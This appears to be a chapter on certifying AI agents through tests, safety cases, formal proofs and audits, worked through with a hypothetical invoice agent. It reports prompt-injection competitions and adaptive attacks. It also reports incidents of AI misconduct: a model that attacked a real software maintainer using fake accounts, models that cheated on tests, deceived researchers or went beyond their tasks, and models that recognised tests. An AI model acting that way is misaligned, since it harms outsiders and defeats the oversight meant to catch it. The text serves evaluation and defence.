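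Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, which applies only to a record without deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

Injuries are much more common, so the record shows far more about them. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap. Differences in reporting might explain part of it, because Waymo raised the human figure to allow for crashes that drivers never report to the police. But the rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was also 82%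 lower, and Waymo didn't adjust the human figure for those.

The comparison covers surface streets only, because Waymo had driven too little on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered the same construction closure on November 5, and that another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

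The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because the record was good evidence about injury crashes on city streets and the state was worried about a different harm under different operating conditions. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone still adds crash-free miles to the record. The cars also shared a weakness, as identical agents would. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall over the same problem.

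The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says this makes firm conclusions difficult, because the current system may differ from the one that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by release would leave too little for statistical analysis. Both are right, and the 82% is best read as an average over past releases. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not this figure, to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

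Waymo's repairs show why the average can't be used to judge the latest version. After similar freeway incidents in May, Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed in late July, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. Its cars may also have kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator is examining whether that fix worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

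## Testing an agent's behaviour

A record of past use builds up slowly, and every failure in it has already cost somebody money. A certifier can instead send the invoice agent forged invoices in a copy of the company's systems where no payment is real, and count its mistakes. The March test, with 200 forgeries among 5,000 invoices, was a simple version of this. How much the certifier can conclude from the count depends largely on choices made before the test.

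### A test of the invoice agent, step by step

A fuller test would measure ability, ordinary reliability and resistance to attack separately, because an agent can be strong in one and weak in another. An agent may match the most complicated invoices correctly and still get an easy one wrong every few days. Another that makes no mistakes with legitimate mail may still pay a skilled fraudster.

| | Ability | Ordinary reliability | Resistance to attack |
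|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the agent do the job? | Does it do the job every time? | Can an outsider make it do harm? |
| Material | 200 complicated invoices, such as part deliveries and credit notes | 100 everyday invoices, each in four layouts | Whatever ten skilled testers write in two weeks |
| Runs | One per invoice | Four per layout, or 1,600 in all | As many as the testers like |
| Pass mark | 190 correct decisions | All 16 runs correct for at least 98 of the invoices | No payment to the testers' account |

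The certifier starts by settling the agent's configuration and recording the model version, the permissions, the hashes of the harness and instructions, and the setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. If the vendor changes any of these during testing, the earlier results are for a different agent.

The next step is to list the harms, each defined narrowly enough that two people who look at the same run will agree on whether it occurred. "Mishandles a payment" is too vague, but the certifier can check "sends money to an account the company has not approved" against a ledger. Leaked e-mail and payments beyond the agent's authority need their own definitions.

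For the reliability test, the certifier can draw scenarios at random from the company's files, so the mix resembles real use. A random sample would contain few attacks and probably no good ones, so somebody has to write those. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful pattern, taken from a public competition. Each of its 41 scenarios specifies a legitimate task, a place where an outsider could plant text, a harmful action and the criteria for success. The harmful action stays close to the agent's normal work. An agent that sorts e-mail might, for example, mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user misses the date. For the invoice agent, the harmful action would be an ordinary-looking payment to an account the certifier controls.

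The test environment needs a mailbox, order records and a stand-in bank that confirms payments without moving money. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to imitate some of their agents' tools and wrote fixed replies for others. The certifier also has to cut the environment off from the internet, because a test of harmful conduct can otherwise harm outsiders.

The agent can respond differently to the same invoice, so the reliability test presents each invoice more than once. Every run starts with the agent's memory in the same state to keep the runs independent.

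The certifier then grades the agent's actions separately from its closing message. A user often sees only that message, and an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction may report that all went well. In the competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the closing message from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. Most scenarios used both checks. For the invoice agent, the stand-in bank's ledger shows where the money went. The certifier should record a false closing message separately in the results, because in real use it would delay the discovery of a fraud.

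The certifier has to set the pass mark before it sees any results. After the March test, in which the agent paid one of the 200 forgeries, the vendor could have proposed a mark of 99% to pass it, and a rival could have proposed 100% to fail it. Setting the mark in advance also lets the certifier work out how likely different agents are to pass. If the runs are independent, a mark of "at most one forgery paid in 200" passes an agent that pays 1 forgery in 1,000 about 98% of the time, and an agent that pays 1 in 50 about 9% of the time. If no forgeries may be paid, the worse agent passes only 2% of the time, but the better one fails 18% of the time. To reduce both kinds of error, the certifier needs to test with more forgeries.

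### Right once and right every time

A score from one run per question can hide a lot of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four questions that differ only in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

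The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 right answers in a row. On this measure, the five models averaged 86%.

The calculation is simple. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random are all correct is

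C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. With five correct runs out of six, the chance is 5/15. A question the model gets right 83% of the time therefore passes the stricter test only a third of the time. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would complete 16 answers without a mistake only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on just one of the four versions. So the certifier needs the four layouts as well as the four repeats, because an agent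 that always misreads one supplier's layout would pass any number of repeats of another.

The choice of model and settings also matters more under the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind across 16 tries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 68% of the groups at its highest reasoning setting and 35% at its lowest. The invoice agent's certificate therefore has to include the reasoning setting as well as the model.

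The 86% is not an estimate for the invoice agent, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the exam's design, and the models answered without tools. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are probably most relevant to invoices that arrive as scans.

### What attack competitions found

The third part of the test is adversarial testing, in which the testers try to make the agent misbehave. Gray Swan, a security company, has run two large public competitions of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. That competition targeted 44 harmful behaviours, according to Gray Swan (2025). Dziemian and colleagues report the second.

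| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |

The similar success rates don't show that agents made no progress between the two competitions, because the models, tasks and rules differed. In the second competition, for instance, an attack usually had to cause harm and also hide it from the user.

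The first competition also included attacks in which the participant gave the agent instructions directly. These succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in third-party material. (Rates per session are higher than rates per attempt.) Planted instructions led to prohibited actions in 36.8% of sessions, breaches of confidentiality in 29.8% and prohibited content in 15.9%. Because the rates differ by type of harm, a certifier can't use an agent's record on leaked e-mail as evidence about fraudulent payments.

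In the second competition, participants succeeded against every model. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since released newer models, so the individual figures are out of date.

Even a 0.5% success rate matters, because a fraudster can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. Independence is a crude assumption, but Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The 0.5% is also an average across beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes.

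Participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real fraudster writing to the invoice agent would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That bound doesn't apply to a fraudster who can read the agent's reply and write again.

### Fixed lists and adaptive opponents

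Competitions are expensive, so a certifier may prefer to collect known attacks and run the same list against every agent. This can identify agents that are vulnerable to those attacks, but passing the test is weak evidence that an agent would resist a determined attacker.

Like a clean record on ordinary e-mail, the score is an average, and a fraudster needs only one attack to work. An agent that resists all 500 listed attacks gets a perfect score, even if an unlisted attack would get it to pay the fraudster.

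*AutoPI* (2026) cites a study of twelve defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security. Zou works for Gray Swan, which runs the competitions and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the study of the twelve defences also supports it.

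Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, says that training models to resist it seems to make attacks much harder to carry out. Willison was discussing an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but still advised against using agents where an attack could cause irreversible damage. By the 3/n bound, 6,000 failed attempts would imply a success rate of at most about 1 in 2,000, but only for further attempts of the same kind by people of the same skill.

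A claim that an agent resists attacks therefore has to describe the attackers as part of the operating conditions. Suppose the claim is that ten experienced testers, who could see the agent's replies but not its instructions, spent two weeks trying to make it pay them and found no way to do it. A bank can compare those testers with the fraudsters it expects. A claim that says only that the agent resisted 99.8% of attacks is much less useful, since nobody can tell how hard the attackers tried.

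### When an agent suspects a test

Even with realistic invoices and skilled testers, the agent may behave differently in use than in the test. The certifier may have overlooked differences between the test environment and the real one, or the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. An incident at AISI in July 2026 involved both problems.

AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model could reach the real internet, and some of its safeguards were off, because AISI wanted to see the full extent of its abilities. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting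 it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The result of nine in 43 is therefore a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves on ordinary work. But agents in use also meet tasks they can't complete, such as paying an urgent invoice that has no matching order, so a certifier should include some in its tests.

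According to the *Incident Report*, AISI's security staff discovered the problem when they noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. A score for whether the model retrieved the data would not have revealed it. Certifiers therefore need to read some runs in full, including successful ones, to look for harms that nobody thought to list.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). When a long task fills a model's working space, the harness replaces the earlier material with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and edited it in up to 16 places, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it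 about the situation.

The edits changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when left to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Several other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. So if a certifier asks the invoice agent whether it would pay an unapproved account, an answer of "no" is very weak evidence that it wouldn't.

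Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
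| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Two kinds of suspicion complicate these figures. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may attack because nobody seems to be at risk, so the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. A model may also recognise that its conduct is being tested and hold back, in which case the test understates the danger. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, showed much higher awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or are only better at recognising the test.

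The zero for GPT-5.5 calls for caution for a different reason. When that model stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. A model that refrains because an attack looks difficult may go ahead when it looks easy, so a certifier should record why an agent stopped as well as whether it did.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model believed everything was simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real people. Good conduct deserves less weight if the model suspected a test. AISI gives a similar warning about its sabotage tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued a sabotage attempt.

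Testers can partly account for a model recognising that it is being tested. They search its written reasoning for signs of suspicion, ask it afterwards what it thought the task was for, and set aside results they can't interpret, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with GPT-6 Astra in the replay. They also make their environments more realistic and remove clues to their own identity, though such clues are hard to eliminate. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent running on OpenClaw had identified the institute by name from inside a sealed environment and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures. A model may also recognise a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning, which is one reason certifiers want access to its internals.

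The invoice agent is easier to test realistically because its work is repetitive. The certifier can build the test from copies of real e-mails and keep forgeries about as rare as they are in actual use. In the March test, forgeries made up 4% of the invoices, which could have been a clue to the agent that it was being tested.

### Grading errors, leaks and tuning

After the runs, the certifier has to grade them, often using a language model for most of the work. Such graders can make mistakes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on tasks that other models graded. The graders sometimes marked equivalent answers differently or accepted substantively wrong answers, and the developers dropped any web-search question on which this happened.

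In a safety test, marking a failure as a pass is more dangerous than the reverse, and harder to detect. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers marked wrong in their exam, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right, but the review didn't cover answers marked right. In the invoice agent's 1,600 reliability runs, a grader that wrongly reported 1% as failures would create about 16 false alarms, which a person could check in a day. Somebody must also reread a random sample of the runs the grader passed to find failures it missed. Fraudulent payments don't need such a grader because they show up in the ledger. A leak may need one, since an agent can disclose a supplier's prices in its own words.

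An agent can also earn a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. Beam's developers used two graders to look for weak tasks. One checked the stated criteria, and the other judged whether the work achieved its purpose. If they disagreed, the criteria probably left room for a shortcut. The invoice agent could pass the resistance test by refusing to pay anyone, so the certifier should mix genuine invoices with the attacks and require the agent to pay the genuine ones.

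Leaks are a problem for any test that a certifier uses more than once. A vendor that obtains the 100 everyday invoices can train the agent on them, and a high score then shows only that the agent has seen the answers. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios for each competition. A certifier can check for leaks by adding new invoices of the same difficulty. If the agent scores 99% on the old invoices and 93% on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. However, keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them.

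A vendor can tune its agent to the test without a leak by submitting the agent, studying the result, adjusting it and submitting again. Even without adjustment, an agent with a 20% chance of passing would pass at least once in five tries 67% of the time. Certifiers can limit this by using new material for each attempt and listing failed attempts on the certificate. They shouldn't discourage repairs, since finding faults that the vendor can fix is a large part of a test's value. But a repair may work only on the invoices that exposed the fault, so the certifier needs different invoices to check it.

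### Faults that only a test finds

Despite these weaknesses, tests reveal faults that no registry record could. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

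A registry entry for an agent built on that model could have been faultless, with a well-known developer, a valid signature and a matching hash. It would have had no bad ratings, because no customer had used the model. OpenAI found the problem by running the model and observing its behaviour. The decision also suggests that testing can be useful even though models can recognise tests, since this one misbehaved under test badly enough for OpenAI to cancel its release. An outside certifier, however, would often have less access and time than OpenAI had.

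For a smaller vendor, one failure can be just as informative. The forged invoice that the invoice agent paid in March is of little use for estimating a failure rate, but the certifier has a record of the whole run. It can see which e-mail the agent relied on and which check it skipped, and it can send the agent 50 similar forgeries to find out how far the fault extends.

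## The evidence a certifier needs beyond test results

Testing the invoice agent on more forged invoices would show how often it accepts them, but not how much money the company would lose as a result. The loss also depends on which accounts the bank will pay, who is allowed to add new accounts, and how soon someone notices the fraud. The certifier needs evidence about all of these factors and a way to show how each piece of evidence bears on the claim.

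### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a safety claim is true. It breaks the claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, explains why the claim follows from them, and gives evidence for each one, such as a test result, a setting or a log. A good case also lists the doubts its writers could not settle.

Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. A fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that every operator write a safety case for its own installations, and Britain made this law in 1992. An inspector can confirm that a platform has the required valves, but the operator must also explain in its safety case why those valves are enough for that platform. British nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have safety cases too.

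Safety cases suit AI agents because agents have no settled standards to meet. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* points out that aircraft software, medical devices and cars have standards for verification before use, whereas business agents in regulated industries have none. Safety cases for AI include Waymo's for new releases and Barrett and colleagues' for a coding agent.

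### Limits the model cannot change

The vendor and the company might write a case that the company will lose no more than $50,000 over 90 days to accounts that fraudsters control. The claim is about money rather than a failure rate because the company can limit its losses without knowing how often the model fails. The certifier can find out which sub-claims hold whatever the model does by assuming that a fraudster writes every payment instruction the agent sends.

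Under that assumption, the $10,000 cap is weak protection, because it limits the size of each payment but not their number. A daily limit fixes this. If D is the daily limit and the company takes t days to notice the fraud and stop the agent, the loss L satisfies

L ≤ D × t

Suppose the average payment is $400, so the agent normally pays out $800,000 a day. The company could set D at $1 million. If the company notices the fraud within three days, it loses at most $3 million.

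The fraud may go unnoticed for much longer than three days. A fraudster who takes one $10,000 payment a day can stay within the daily limit, and the real suppliers may not ask for their money for two months. By then the fraudster would have $600,000.

The company can remove t from the calculation by limiting the money it has sent to unconfirmed accounts. It puts a gateway between the agent and the bank, a small program that holds the only bank login and pays only accounts on an approved list. Each new account starts on trial and can receive $10,000 in all until an employee phones the supplier, on a number that didn't come from the invoice, and confirms that the money arrived. If the gateway allows five trial accounts at once,

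L ≤ 5 × $10,000 = $50,000

This bound holds however long the fraud lasts, because a fraudster's account never passes the trial. But it can delay honest suppliers, because a sixth new supplier has to wait until a place is free.

| Limits in force | Most that fraudsters can receive |
|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment | $20 million a day at the usual pace |
| The same, plus $1 million a day in total | $1 million a day until somebody notices |
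| The same, plus five trial accounts at $10,000 each | $50,000 in all |

Such limits can be worth more than extra confidence in the model. If the earlier claim of one fraudulent payment in 100,000 is true, the expected loss over 90 days is at most $18,000. Suppose the certifier gives that claim a 90% probability, and that if it is false the company loses the most its limits allow. With only the daily limit and three days to notice, the expected loss is

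0.9 × $18,000 + 0.1 × $3,000,000 = $316,200

More testing that raised the probability to 99% would reduce this to $47,820. Adding the trial accounts and leaving the probability at 90% would reduce it to $21,200.

A second sign-off adds less protection than it seems to. If a clerk must approve every payment above $5,000, a fraudster can ask for $4,900. Sign-off on every payment to a trial account is harder to avoid, but the clerk has to see the original invoice, because a clerk who sees only the agent's summary is still relying on the model.

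Reversing a payment works best before the money has left. The gateway could hold each payment to a trial account for two days so an employee can cancel it. Once the fraudster has emptied the account, a recall may recover nothing, so the case should count recovered money as zero.

### The case with its doubts

The $50,000 bound rests on four sub-claims. A fifth, about the model's conduct, supports the lower expected loss.

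| Sub-claim | What it depends on | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money can leave only through the gateway | The company's bank arrangements | The bank's list of logins and cards | Someone may have given the agent a company card for small purchases |
| 2. The agent can't change the list or the limits | Permissions | Live settings, and attempts to change them | The agent may be able to obtain an employee's login |
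| 3. Unconfirmed money never exceeds $50,000 | The gateway's code | A review or formal proof | Two simultaneous payments may both use the same remaining allowance |
| 4. No account passes its trial without a genuine call | Two employees | Call records and interviews | A busy employee may use the number on the invoice |
| 5. The agent pays at most one fraudster in 100,000 payments | The model and harness | Tests and logs | An attacker may find a wording that nobody tested |

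If the certifier thinks each of the first four sub-claims has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4%, even if their failures are related. The certifier can then be at least 96% confident in the $50,000 claim. At 5% each, that minimum drops to 80%, so a case with many sub-claims needs strong evidence for each.

The bound also excludes losses from a supplier that passes its trial honestly and later turns to fraud. Only the cap, the daily limit and any weekly limit per supplier protect the company from these losses.

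Leaks of e-mail are much harder to limit with controls outside the model. The company could let the agent write only to approved suppliers, but the agent could still tell one supplier another's prices, and nobody can reverse a disclosure. Any argument that the agent won't leak e-mail therefore has to rest mostly on evidence of how the model behaves.

### Documents, settings, logs and interviews

Design documents show where the designers put each limit. A $10,000 cap may be a rule in the gateway or only a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the model can fail to follow. The documents also list the attacks the designers considered, so the certifier can look for others. But they describe the planned system, which may differ from the one in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, warns that a short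 audit can miss gaps between a company's documents and its practice.

Permission settings show what an agent is allowed to do in practice, provided the certifier exports them from the live system. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes giving each deployment an auditable profile that translates company policy into a mandate for the agent. A certifier could compare this profile with the live settings line by line.

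Each permission setting can be correct while the combination is dangerous. The invoice agent is allowed to read the mailbox but has no login for the gateway. If the gateway sends password-reset links to that mailbox, a planted instruction could lead the agent to request one and use it to log in. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of mistake as "safe components, unsafe assembly". The certifier can find it only by trying to get around the permissions with the whole system connected.

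Logs of real use show what the agent attempted as well as what it achieved. If the gateway blocked 12 payments to unlisted accounts in 90 days, the limit worked, and the model is easier to fool than the company's losses suggest. But a log contains only what somebody chose to record, and the operator may be able to edit it, so the certifier should compare it with the bank's records and choose which entries to examine. If employees skipped the phone call for 5% of new accounts, a random sample of 59 new accounts has a 95% chance of including at least one where the call was skipped.

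The log doesn't record why an employee skipped the call, so the certifier has to ask. It helps to ask what the employee does when a supplier doesn't answer on the last day of the month. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an examination around interviews of this kind. It includes a list of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, questions for each group, and a scale for comparing the system with best practice. They tried it on a large private company's document-tagging tool and a government agency's tool for allocating housing help, and report early evidence that it finds problems specific to each system.

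Kim and colleagues don't try to show that a good process causes good outcomes, which would take long studies across many fields. So interviews are strong evidence for sub-claim 4, which is about what employees do, but weak evidence for sub-claim 5, because a careful team can still build an agent that pays a fraudster.

### Formal proof and the code around the model

A formal proof can give stronger evidence about the gateway's code than any test, because it shows that the code has a stated property for every input the proof covers, including those no tester tried. Another program, the proof checker, examines each step and rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow, so it matters little who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model may write nonsense, but the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

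Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. In a project that Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced in October 2026, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines.

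EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that pass data to a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. x86 processors are used in far more computers but are harder to model. Eight days later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof for a complete Linux program on x86.

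If the invoice agent opened attachments with a proved library, the proof could rule out attacks in which a malformed file corrupts the program's memory and gives the attacker control. The library could still misread $1,000 as $10,000, because the proof covers crashes, not misreadings. A well-formed file with a hidden instruction would also pass through the library without error and reach the model.

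No one can prove that the model never pays a fraudster, partly because the model has billions of weights, but mainly because whether an invoice is genuine depends on facts outside the system. A supplier and a thief using the supplier's account could send the same e-mail, word for word, and no calculation on the text alone could give the right answer in both cases. A proof can cover the rule that unconfirmed money never exceeds $50,000, because that rule concerns only numbers in the gateway's memory.

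Even for the gateway, a proof's value depends on the statement it proves. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. For example, a proof that every payment is at most $10,000 doesn't limit the total, and a proof that assumes one request at a time doesn't resolve the doubt about simultaneous payments in sub-claim 3. A certifier should therefore read the exact statement and its assumptions rather than rely on the label "formally verified", which Keles notes people use for many different things.

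### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's behavior by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while it works, for patterns that correspond to ideas such as "this is a test". This is useful to a certifier mainly because the activations may show something the model doesn't write down.

Models are writing down less of their thinking, so a certifier who finds no sign of suspicion in an agent's written reasoning learns less than before. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

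Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full explanation of how models work, but this has proved difficult. It now focuses on work that can help safety within about 18 months, such as building monitors that inspect activations and investigating why models behave badly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had also turned from full explanation to more practical goals.

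At present, these tools can support a sub-claim about particular runs, such as that a monitor found no sign of test-awareness in 200 of them, but they can't establish that a model has no tendency to obey a fraudster. How much the sub-claim shows depends on how often the monitor misses test-awareness. If it detects 80% of cases, 200 runs without an alarm are consistent with test-awareness in up to 1.9% of runs. The 80% is hard to measure because there is no independent record of which runs involved test-awareness.

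A model's activations are more useful after a failure. In March the invoice agent paid a forgery, and activations from that run might show whether the model missed the changed bank details or noticed them and paid anyway. An agent that missed them needs to read invoices better, while one that noticed them needs different training or instructions. But if the agent uses a hosted model, only the model's developer can examine its activations.

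### Degrees of access

How much of this evidence a certifier can collect depends on its access. With black-box access, it can only send the agent inputs and see what comes back. In March the agent paid 1 of 200 forgeries, and two very different agents could produce that result. One has a model that resists 99.5% of forgeries unaided. The other has a model that obeys half of them and a filter that stops 99% of the resulting payments. The second agent would be easy to defraud for anyone who got past the filter.

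A certifier that can switch the filter off will quickly notice the difference. Brundage and colleagues allow this even at their lowest level of audit. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of training and testing logs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. Access to the organisation is separate and covers incident reports, interviews and records of decisions.

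Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how far others can rely on the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
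| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
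| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

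Those prices make sense for a developer whose models run inside thousands of agents, but not for one invoice agent that could lose $50,000 to fraudsters. It would be sensible for an audit of the model's developer to cover the base model, and for the agent's certifier to examine the harness, the permissions and the gateway. The certifier still has to test the whole agent and check which model the audit covered. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and readers assume the result applies to its other systems.

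### Graded verdicts for an agent

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* grades the agent instead of the audit. Its certificate applies within an "Agent Operational Envelope" with five parts. For the invoice agent, they might be:

- permissions: it may pay listed accounts but not add one;
- domain: supplier invoices;
- safety properties: it never sends a payment instruction for an unlisted account;
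- governance rules: the tax and money-laundering laws that apply;
- autonomy: it acts alone within its limits and asks a person when unsure.

Autonomy has four levels, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards. More autonomous agents are tested on more scenarios and need a higher pass mark. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is Approved. One that passes at least 80% but less than 95% is Conditional, and an authorised person must review it before use. Below 80%, the agent is Rejected.

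The envelope is useful because it records operating conditions as a definite boundary that the certifier can test. Scenarios based on an industry's rules can also reveal faults that a general test would probably miss. At a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers missed two names on a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation showed that the cause was a faulty setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

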